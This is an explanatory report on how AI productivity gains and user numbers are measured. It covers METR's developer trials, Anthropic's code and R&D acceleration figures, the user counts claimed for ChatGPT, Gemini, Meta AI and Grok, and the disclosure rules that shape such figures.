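Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested AI on work much closer to an ordinary programming job. They belong to Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. AI companies give METR access to their models but do not pay it for its work, according to the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

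The trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on mature open-source projects, with which they had an average of five years' experience. They described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so they could not save the easy tasks for AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

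Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. After finishing all 246 tasks, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent. But tasks took 19 per cent longer on average when AI was allowed.

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent. The true slowdown could therefore have been very small, but a saving of 20 per cent is well outside that range. The trial is stronger evidence that these developers misjudged their own speed than that AI slowed them down badly.

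Critics can fairly object that 16 people are too few to represent programmers in general. These developers also knew their code unusually well, so an assistant could add little, and they had only moderate experience with AI tools. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards. In a progress report, METR (2025) called the result a "snapshot" of early-2025 AI in a specific setting and reported that an economist had replicated the statistics. METR and its critics therefore largely agree that the 19 per cent slowdown does not apply to all programmers, and it certainly does not apply to the much more capable tools of late 2026.

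The same progress report helps explain why this trial and GitHub's had such different results. METR ran an AI agent, a program that works through a task by itself, on a few of the developers' tasks. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. GitHub stopped timing when the code passed its tests. At that point, a programmer working on a real project may still have hours of corrections to make before the code is accepted.

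People can also underestimate how much a tool helped them. In GitHub's experiment, programmers who had used Copilot for an hour estimated that it had made them 35 per cent more productive, well below the measured gain. The other group watched a one-minute video about Copilot and estimated how much it would have helped them. Their average answer was also 35 per cent, so the users' estimate probably reflects what they expected from Copilot more than what it did for them.

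### Programmers who will not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
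| Change in time per task with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The average has moved from a slowdown to a saving, although both newer intervals include zero. METR believes the true saving is probably larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were often missing from the trial.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI would save 10 per cent of the time on seven of them and 80 per cent on the other three. With AI, all ten would take 69 hours instead of 100, a saving of 31 per cent. But a developer who submits those three tasks to a trial risks being assigned to do them without AI, which would take 30 hours instead of 6. If the developer leaves them out, the researchers measure a saving of only 10 per cent.

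Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared programming by hand to walking across a city when used to taking an Uber. Others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people who would have to work without AI half the time.

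Some of the missing data was lost after the tasks were randomly assigned. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers tend to abandon the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers also often did something else while an AI agent worked, which made it hard for them to report how long each task had taken.

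Those who refused gave up paid work on their own projects to avoid working without AI, which shows a strong preference for it. Such a preference can mean that the tool is faster or that it makes the work more pleasant, and the developers in the first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was not.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to adjust the second trial's results for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. Other assumptions gave estimates of 5 to 25 per cent. No statistical adjustment can recover the tasks that developers never submitted, so these figures depend heavily on guesses about them.

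METR is considering several new designs, but each has drawbacks. If the researchers set the tasks, developers cannot withhold any, but the trial would have the main weakness of GitHub's experiment. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also solve that problem, but even more developers might refuse to join. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more of them to take part.

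METR (2026) has gone back to asking people for their own estimates. In its May survey, the median respondent estimated working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expects this difference because people use AI for some jobs that they would not have bothered to do by hand. A programmer who builds a chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked 30 times as fast, but if the chart was never worth five hours, those ten minutes produced much less than 30 times their usual value.

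The respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025 with different people, measured a slowdown. METR is cautious about the size of the survey's figures and notes that its own staff gave lower ones. The upward trend is easier to believe, because the tools have improved so much and the second trial also suggests an increase.

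### Time savings estimated by the vendor's own model

For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic used its own AI, Claude, to estimate time savings instead of running a trial or survey. Claude analysed 100,000 real conversations from the company's chat service and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. It estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI and that using Claude cut this by about 80 per cent, to about 18 minutes. Anthropic then used these estimates to project how much AI could raise productivity across the US economy.

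The method covers far more people and kinds of work than any trial, and it does not require anyone to give up AI. It also keeps the conversations private, because the researchers do not need to read them.

Anthropic checked whether Claude's estimates stayed consistent when researchers reworded the question, and compared them with recorded times for software tasks. Claude predicted those times somewhat less accurately than the programmers had. The comparison is a useful test of Claude's estimates of how long a task takes by hand, at least for software, but it does not test the estimates of how long the task takes with Claude's help, because a transcript does not show how long the person kept working after the conversation ended.

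Anthropic acknowledges that the method does not count later work, such as checking and correcting what Claude wrote. Including it can change the result a lot. Suppose the average user spends 18 minutes with Claude and 20 minutes checking the answer, and one answer in five is so useless that the user has to do the 90-minute task by hand, which adds an average of 18 minutes. The total is 56 minutes, and the saving falls from 80 to 38 per cent.

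Anthropic corrected part of this itself. In its next analysis, of 1 million chat conversations and 1 million transcripts from other companies' software, it also had Claude estimate how often it succeeded. The Decoder reports that complex tasks offered larger time savings but failed more often, and that Anthropic roughly halved its productivity forecast as a result. Few vendors publish so large a revision to their own headline number. But the success rate was still Claude's own estimate, and a transcript often ends before anyone knows whether the answer worked. Anthropic also classified 52 per cent of the chats as collaborative, meaning that the user and Claude developed the answer together, so those answers also took the user's time between messages.

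### Why more code is not more work done

AI companies also measure how much code is written. According to a securities filing reported by Infobae (October 2026) in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions that month, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

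The two figures are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 90 per cent of the code and the total per engineer was 45 times the 2024 level, the engineers' own 10 per cent would be 4.5 times everything they contributed in 2024. They are unlikely to write that much by hand now. Claude would have to write at least 97.8 per cent for the engineers' own contribution to be no larger than the 2024 total. Claude's share may really be that high, since the figure in the filing is only "over 90", or the two figures may be based on different ways of counting code.

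Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 8 for the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021 to 2024. Such a large jump in three months suggests that the company produced more code and also changed what it counted.

Even a perfect count would not show how much more the engineers achieve. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half planning, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If AI cut the writing time to zero and changed nothing else, the engineer could finish at most twice as many projects, and would produce at most twice as much code if each project still needed the same amount. A 45-fold increase therefore means that at least one of three things has happened, and probably all three have: AI has taken over some of the other work too, projects contain more code than before, and engineers now produce code they would once have considered a waste of time.

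METR's first trial gives some evidence that AI-assisted code is longer. The ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they had access. AI slowed developers down in this trial, so a manager who judged them by the amount of code would have wrongly concluded that it had made them more productive.

More code can also be a drawback, because someone has to maintain it. An engineer who replaces 500 lines with 50 that do the same job has improved the program but lowered the line count. Using AI to translate an entire program into another programming language can add hundreds of thousands of lines, although customers may notice no difference. Employees also have a reason to add lines when their company celebrates the total.

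The 90 per cent figure is still evidence of how heavily Anthropic relies on its own product. A company whose customers depend on its software would not accept so much AI-written code if most of it failed. But a buyer who wants to know how many more features the same team could deliver needs a count of finished features, a count of the defects customers later found in them, and the hours spent building the features and fixing the defects.

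### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether an AI company's models are improving faster, a question closer to what its researchers are paid to achieve. Anthropic gave METR internal data from mid-August to late October. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but that METR did not try out those models itself. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

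Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani quote the report's finding that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

METR's published evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate without the newest unreleased models was about 1.7. The choice of method matters even more, as Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's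 overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish, and the team said 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. For example, if the pace had doubled, it would have been only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

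*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, while AI agents were still too weak to have helped much. Anthropic may have made the same change in training methods later. METR's findings partly fit this explanation, since METR judged that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Its case that AI had become the main cause by October 2026 depends on evidence that outsiders cannot fully see.

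The investigation makes it possible to compare several measures of how much AI speeds up work at one company.

| What was measured at Anthropic | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | More than 45 times the 2024 level | The company's count |
| Staff members' speed at their own work, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal polls on Slack, the office chat program |
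| Engineers' productivity, late 2025 | 1.5 times | The company's survey of 132 engineers |
| Improvement of models on well-specified tasks, October 2026 | About 2 times the earlier pace | METR's judgement, from internal data |

The figure for late 2025 comes from an article by the technology publisher O'Reilly, and the 12 from Brinsa, who says METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The figures need not contradict each other, because an engineer who works 12 times as fast on some tasks may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere. But a reader who saw only the 45 or the 12 would greatly overestimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

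METR had already criticised Anthropic's reliance on staff opinions in its May review of an earlier risk report. METR (2026) wrote that a survey of Anthropic's employees provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

### A public claim that was too low

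Anthropic publicly described a smaller speed-up from AI than METR estimated. In an August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

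According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but most readers would take it to mean a number well below 2. It misleads in the same way as many advertisements, except that it makes the effect sound smaller.

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe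 from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

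The company's reason is plausible, because a description of what makes research faster would be valuable to competitors. The arrangement also gave METR some protection, since it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Many software vendors release a number without evidence or outside review, but here METR had seen the data, was not paid by Anthropic and could publicly disagree with the company.

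## ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok: what counts as a user

OpenAI, Google and Meta have each announced that a billion people use their AI assistant, but OpenAI's figure is weekly, while Google's and Meta's are monthly. Meta's assistant is also part of apps such as WhatsApp and Facebook, where people can open it by accident. The companies count their own users, and outsiders cannot repeat the count. AI companies have been more precise in documents that the law requires. SpaceX, which owns the Grok chatbot and the social network X, defined its users in the prospectus for its share sale, and EU law requires OpenAI to report how many Europeans use ChatGPT's search feature.

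### The choices behind a user count

Suppose 100 people use an app every day and another 300 use it once a month. On an average day the app has about 110 users. In an average week it has about 175, made up of all the daily users and about a quarter of the others. Over the whole month it has 400. All three figures are accurate, but the monthly one is more than twice the weekly one.

If the counting rules stay the same, a monthly count cannot be lower than the count for any week in that month, because everyone who used the product that week also used it that month. Outsiders can use this to check some claims against each other.

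Sending a message is a stricter test of use than opening the app. If 400 people open an app in a month and 100 of them never send a message, the company can report either 400 users or 300.

Companies usually count accounts, devices or browsers because they cannot count people directly. Someone with a personal account, a work account and a phone that is not logged in may count as three users. A family that shares one account counts as one user, so some errors lower the total. Bots, which are programs that operate accounts automatically, can also count as users.

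Where people encounter the assistant also matters. Someone who installs a separate app probably wants to use it, but someone who sees an AI feature inside a messaging app may only want to write to a friend.

| Product | Claim | Period | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | Week | In OpenAI's research, people who sent a message |
| Gemini app | More than 1 billion (August 2026) | Month | Google's announcement has no definition |
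| Meta AI | 1 billion (May 2025) | Month | People who used it in any of Meta's apps |
| X and Grok combined | About 550 million (March 2026) | 30 days | Registered users who interacted with either |
| Grok's AI features | About 117 million (March 2026) | 30 days | The part of the 550 million who used them |

### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI usually quotes weekly users. It announced 700 million in August 2025 and more than 800 million at its developer conference that October (OpenAI, 2025). The figure reached 900 million in February 2026, a billion in July and 1.2 billion in September.

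OpenAI's clearest definition of an active user comes from its research in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which counts anyone who sent a message in the previous seven days. Someone who opens ChatGPT only to reread an old answer does not count. The research covers only individual plans and leaves out users under 18. The advertised totals are broader. According to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users, up 4x from last year* (2025), the 700 million included people on company and university plans. The requirement to send a message may therefore not apply to the advertised totals.

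The totals can also include the same person more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* describes a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and universities. The researchers counted logged-in users by their login details and other visitors by cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. Someone who visits from two devices without logging in counts twice, as does someone who deletes their cookies and returns. The researchers acknowledged that this could inflate the count.

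Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many duplicates there are. If they made up a tenth of the 1.2 billion, about 1.08 billion people would remain. Radar Digital found no proof that OpenAI had manipulated the numbers, and there is some evidence that the company takes them seriously. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) cites a report that figures shared inside the company in July showed ChatGPT close to a billion weekly users, which fits the public claims. OpenAI also missed its target of a billion by the end of 2025, which it could have met more easily by inflating the count.

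OpenAI uses a weekly measure, but its wording has not always been clear. On 31 July 2026 it announced that "our models now reach more than one billion active users", according to CTV News. This sentence doesn't specify a time period, and "our models" could cover more than ChatGPT. Less than two weeks later, a spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users.

ChatGPT took about five months to grow from 900 million users to a billion, then only about two months to add another 200 million. Students returning to school and university in September may explain part of this, but a change in the counting rules could produce the same jump. It is unclear when OpenAI began to include visitors who are not logged in, though it probably did so before 2026. In the 2025 study, the total including these visitors was more than 700 million in late July of that year, which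 matches the number OpenAI announced a few days later.

OpenAI's claims about paying customers changed in scope during 2026. It reported 50 million in February and 100 million paid plans in December, but Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*, points out that the December figure combines consumers and businesses, while the February one covered only consumers. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February. The comparable starting point is therefore about 59 million, and growth over the ten months was about 70 per cent instead of 100.

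The company also uses its weekly total to promote advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* credits the free version, which carries advertisements, with helping to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users. Only the Free and Go plans show advertisements, so an advertiser cannot reach everyone in the total. Paying customers make little difference, because about 1.1 billion weekly users would remain even if none of the 100 million paid plans carried advertisements. Geography probably matters more, because the advertising platform covered 89 countries in October, according to Radar Digital. A bakery in Lyon needs to know how many people nearby use the Free and Go plans, and it cannot work this out from a worldwide total.

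User numbers may become less important to OpenAI. Radar Digital cites a Bloomberg report that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told employees to prioritize a measure of the present value of future revenue.

### Google's billion a month

Google announced in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) that its assistant had passed one billion monthly users on 11 August. According to The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users*, the count covers people who open the Gemini app or its website. It leaves out AI Mode in Google Search, which also has more than a billion monthly users, and the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs. Google could have advertised a much larger number by including them.

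Gemini's count is less demanding than OpenAI's because it covers a whole month. Ars Technica noted that it includes people who used Gemini only once in the past month. A billion monthly users could mean anything from about 250 million users in an average week, if each came once a month, to a billion, if everyone came every week. The Next Web reports that daily users tripled in a year, but without a starting figure this does not narrow the range.

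Much of the news coverage nevertheless presented Gemini as catching up with ChatGPT. Lindsay McCallum, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told The Verge that ChatGPT had "crossed 1 billion monthly users some time ago" but declined to give its current monthly total. A month cannot have fewer users than one of its weeks, so ChatGPT must have had at least a billion monthly users in July, and probably well over that. The two products are hard to compare because Google does not publish a weekly figure for Gemini and OpenAI does not publish a current monthly figure for ChatGPT.

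Gemini's growth over several quarters is easier to judge, because Google has used the same kind of measure throughout. Google reported 400 million monthly users in May 2025, 750 million in February 2026 and more than 950 million in late July. The Next Web calculates from the last figure that Gemini gained 50 million users in the following fortnight, but the gain would be only about 10 million if "more than 950 million" meant 990 million.

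Google can promote Gemini through Android, Search and Chrome, each of which already had more than a billion users, so some people may have opened the app because it was on their phone. But Google also reports more than 100 million active Gemini users on iPhones and iPads. The Next Web considers this the strongest number in the announcement, because those people had to look for the app.

### Meta AI inside other apps

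Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders in May 2025 that a billion people used Meta AI each month. NDTV's *Meta AI Bot, Gen AI, Used A Billion Times Monthly* (2025) reports that it was not clear how many had sought out the assistant. Meta had launched a separate Meta AI app on 29 April, and Zuckerberg claimed a billion users in the launch video, so essentially all of them must have come from Meta's other products.

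Engadget's *Meta AI already has 1 billion active users* notes that Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger all contain Meta AI and that people can easily interact with it without meaning to. For example, someone who types a friend's name into a search box might get an answer from the assistant instead.

Even rare accidental use could add many users to a monthly count. More than 3 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps. If one in ten of them used the assistant only once a month, by mistake, they would add 300 million to the monthly total but only about 75 million to a weekly one. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the true rate could be far lower. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many people sent the assistant at least two messages, or came back in a second week.

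Some of the use is certainly deliberate. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that use was growing fastest on WhatsApp, where people can chat with the assistant, ask it questions and have it make images. The billion is still not comparable with the number of users of an app that people choose to open. Meta has a good reason to build the assistant into WhatsApp, though, because people may find it more useful than a separate app if they don't have to install anything.

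Google faced a similar choice in the same month. Its AI Overviews, which appear automatically above search results, had more than 1.5 billion users, while the Gemini app had 400 million. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google Search was bringing generative AI to more people than any other product, but he gave a separate figure for the Gemini app, so readers could tell how many people had opened the assistant.

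### X and Grok in a share prospectus

SpaceX acquired xAI, the company behind Grok and X, in February 2026. SpaceX published a prospectus in May, before selling shares to the public in June. X had claimed 600 million monthly users for about two years, according to Social Media Today. The prospectus gave about 550 million for X and Grok combined as of 31 March.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of 1 June, contains a much fuller definition than the other companies' announcements, in line with US securities guidance on company metrics. A monthly active user must:

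- have interacted with X or Grok at least once in the 30 days up to the date of measurement
- have done so through a web browser or a mobile app
- have registered for an account on X or Grok

SpaceX uses sign-in data to avoid double-counting people who use both products. It warns that this may miss some duplicates and that the result is an estimate.

The 550 million monthly users may also include bots, because the definition of a monthly user has no step for removing them. The prospectus describes these users as part of a total of about 1.3 billion "supported accounts", which logged in at least once in 12 months, and SpaceX states that this total may include fake, spam or bot accounts.

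Social Media Today and others attributed the 550 million to X alone. X's own total cannot be higher than that, and it is lower if some people use Grok without using X. It is therefore at least 50 million below the old claim of 600 million. That claim may still have been true when X made it. People may have left since, although the combined total had risen from 520 million in December, so X would have needed to lose users and then regain some. X may also have counted visitors without accounts. The old number cannot be checked because X published no definition like the one in the prospectus.

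Only about 117 million of the 550 million monthly users used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million three months earlier. SpaceX separates these users from the rest by the source of the requests that reach its servers. A slide used to market SpaceX shares shows "~550M" monthly active users under the heading "AI", with a footnote. The heading matches the company's structure, because its AI division includes X, but an investor who glanced at the slide could easily conclude that 550 million people used SpaceX's AI.

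Osmonbekov (2026), in *Top analyst*, calculates that 1.6 per cent of Grok's 117 million monthly users pay for it (1.9 million subscribers), compared with about 5 per cent for ChatGPT in 2025. The gap may look larger than it is, because Grok's share is of monthly users and ChatGPT's may be of weekly users. ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers in February 2026 were 5.6 per cent of its weekly users, and would have been a smaller share of its monthly users. If half of Grok's monthly users used it in an average week, subscribers would be about 3.2 per cent of its weekly users, which is closer to ChatGPT's share but still below it.

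The user figures in SpaceX's prospectus are the company's own estimates. Auditors examined its financial statements, which cover items such as revenue and losses, but not the user figures. Some reports gave the prospectus more authority than it has. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, called the figures the "first SEC-audited X and Grok metrics" since 2022, but the SEC did not audit them. The cover of the prospectus states that the SEC has not "passed on the adequacy or accuracy" of the document. The figures are still more credible than a post on social media, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives SpaceX a strong reason to be careful.

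The prospectus did help expose weaker numbers. A month earlier, Digital Applied's *Twitter / X Statistics 2026* (2026) had reported 611 million monthly users for X and 14.2 million subscribers to X Premium, its paid version. According to Social Media Today, the filing shows about 4.4 million paying for X Premium and Premium+, less than a third of the agency's number. The agency's 611 million was also further from the filing's total than "about 600 million" would have been, though it looks more reliable because it seems to come from an exact count.

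### ChatGPT search under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. The law calls these users "active recipients". OpenAI publishes this number for ChatGPT's web search feature.

An active recipient of a search engine is someone who has submitted a query and been shown information from the websites it covers. Under the law's introductory notes, the person does not need an account, and companies should, where possible, count someone only once even if they use both the website and the app. Companies may leave out bots if they can do so without tracking people further. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for the largest services, published more guidance on counting in 2023, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

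The count therefore excludes someone who asks ChatGPT for a birthday poem and gets it without a web search. OpenAI's reports show how quickly the number of people who use search has grown.

| Six months ending | Average monthly recipients of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
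| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The latest figure, from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, equals about two in five EU residents. The number of search recipients can grow faster than ChatGPT's total user base. Between March 2025 and September 2026, search recipients in the EU grew 4.5-fold, while OpenAI's claimed weekly users worldwide grew 2.4-fold, from 500 million to 1.2 billion. Part of the difference probably comes from existing users whose conversations began to include web searches. OpenAI said in early 2026 that search use had nearly tripled in a year.

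A six-month average also understates the current number of users when a service is growing. If a product grew steadily from 60 million monthly users in the first month to 180 million in the sixth, its average would be 120 million, a third below the latest month's figure. ChatGPT search may therefore have had far more than 120.4 million EU users by September 2025.

OpenAI says it calculated the number only to comply with the DSA and warns against relying on it for other purposes. The caution is reasonable, since the count covers one feature in one region. But OpenAI had less reason to inflate this number than companies have to inflate the user counts they advertise. A high count benefits a company that sells advertising, but under the DSA it brings more regulation, so if OpenAI had any reason to distort the figure, it was to lower it.

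Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can receive a designation that brings stricter duties. ChatGPT search was just below this threshold in March 2025 and far above it six months later, but the European Commission did not designate ChatGPT until 31 August 2026. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, attributes the uncertainty to a debate over whether an AI assistant is a search engine. The Commission decided that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web.

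PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on the same day, relying on the companies' declared user numbers rather than its own count. ChatGPT would have exceeded the threshold even if its declared count were three times too high. But Roblox estimated 46.6 million users, so an overcount of 4 per cent would have been enough to put it above the threshold.

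The designation brings outside checks that no other ChatGPT user count has had. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules. It must then pay for an independent audit every year, give regulators data on request and let approved researchers study the service's risks. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026) reports that fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. The auditors examine whether a company meets its duties under the DSA, which include publishing the user count. The Commission can also ask a company to explain how it calculated the count and what data it used. These checks apply to the EU search figure but not to OpenAI's claim of 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide.

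### Estimates from app panels and web traffic

Research firms estimate audiences without the AI companies' help. They can recruit a panel of people who let software record which apps they open. The firm adjusts the results so that the panel resembles the wider population by country, age and type of phone, then scales them up. Firms can also estimate visits to a website from such a panel's browsing and from data that internet companies share.

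A large panel makes its results look more certain than they are, because people who agree to share their data are not a random sample. Sensor Tower, one of the best-known firms, tracks 5 million consumers, according to The Information. If these were a random sample of 5.4 billion people, 15 per cent of whom used ChatGPT, the estimate would be 810 million users, with a sampling error of less than 2 million either way. But if a fifth of the 5.4 billion lived in countries with few panel members, and the firm assumed that 10 per cent of them used ChatGPT when the true share was 20 per cent, the estimate would be 108 million too low. A larger panel with the same gaps would not correct this.

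Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 810 million monthly users in November 2025. OpenAI had claimed more than 800 million weekly users in October, and The Information reported Sensor Tower's estimate in an article whose headline put ChatGPT near 900 million weekly users. A service can't have fewer monthly users than weekly users if both figures measure the same thing, so either the 810 million and 900 million figures measure different things or at least one is wrong.

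Duplicates in OpenAI's count could be one reason. They would have to make up a tenth of the 900 million weekly users to bring the total down to 810 million, and more if some people used ChatGPT only once or twice a month. The panel may also have missed users in countries where it had few members. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT was growing fastest in Africa and Asia in relative terms. The two figures may also have covered different products. For example, if the estimate included only the phone app, it would leave out people who used ChatGPT only in a browser.

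Panels may be more reliable for measuring growth, because an error that stays the same from month to month largely cancels out. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* uses outside estimates this way, and reports that monthly users grew by about 30 per cent for Gemini and 5 per cent for ChatGPT between August and November 2025. Yet OpenAI's own count of weekly users rose by 14 per cent between early August and early October alone.

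Both growth rates could be right. Take the app with 100 people who come daily and 300 who come once a month. If 50 of the monthly visitors start coming daily, the monthly total stays at 400, but the weekly total rises 21 per cent, from 175 to about 212. ChatGPT's weekly count could have grown faster than its monthly one because people used it more often. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT’s user growth has slowed*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, suggested that the slow monthly growth might mean ChatGPT was running out of new users. Sensor Tower's later data weakened that reading. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* reports that the firm put ChatGPT at a billion monthly users in May 2026, 23 per cent more than in November.

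Combining an outside estimate with a company's own number can mislead readers even more. In February, Fortune (2026) compared Google's claim of 750 million monthly Gemini users with Sensor Tower's estimate of 810 million for ChatGPT, and wrote that "the gap is narrowing rapidly". On those figures, ChatGPT was only 8 per cent ahead. But Sensor Tower had estimated 346 million users for Gemini the previous November, when Google's latest claim was 650 million. By Sensor Tower's estimates for that month, ChatGPT had 2.3 times as many users as Gemini.

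The companies' own figures also show a much wider gap than Fortune's. OpenAI claimed 900 million weekly users that February, so ChatGPT's monthly total should have been at least 150 million above Gemini's. Fortune was probably right that Gemini was catching up, since Gemini had gained 100 million users in a quarter.

Website traffic is even harder to convert into a number of people. Fortune reports that Gemini passed 2 billion monthly visits in January 2026, which could come from 2 billion people visiting once or 100 million visiting 20 times. Visits can also fall while use of a product grows. Someone who switches from opening ChatGPT in a browser once a day to using the phone app twice a day doubles their use, but the website loses about 30 visits a month.

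## Disclosure rules and outside checks

SpaceX defined its users more carefully in its share prospectus than its rivals did in their announcements, and OpenAI reports how many people in Europe use its search because EU law requires it. Other laws and voluntary practices also push companies to explain their figures. These laws and practices differ in whether a company must define a figure, whether outsiders see the data behind it, and what happens if the figure is wrong.

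| Instrument | Must the company define the figure? | Who outside sees the data? | What happens if the figure is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Generally yes | Auditors, for the annual accounts | Investors can sue and the SEC can act |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Yes, for high-risk systems | Regulators, on request | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
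| Advertising rules | Usually not | Regulators, if they investigate | Usually the company withdraws the claim |
| System cards | No | Only people the company invites | No specific penalty in most cases |
| Independent audits | Depends on the law or contract | The auditor | Depends on who receives the report |

### Company metrics in securities filings

Companies publicly traded in the United States often report figures that do not come from their accounts, such as the number of subscribers or monthly users. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis* covers these metrics and took effect in February 2020. KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020) explains that the SEC generally expects a company to define each metric, describe the calculation, and state why it is useful to investors and how managers use it.

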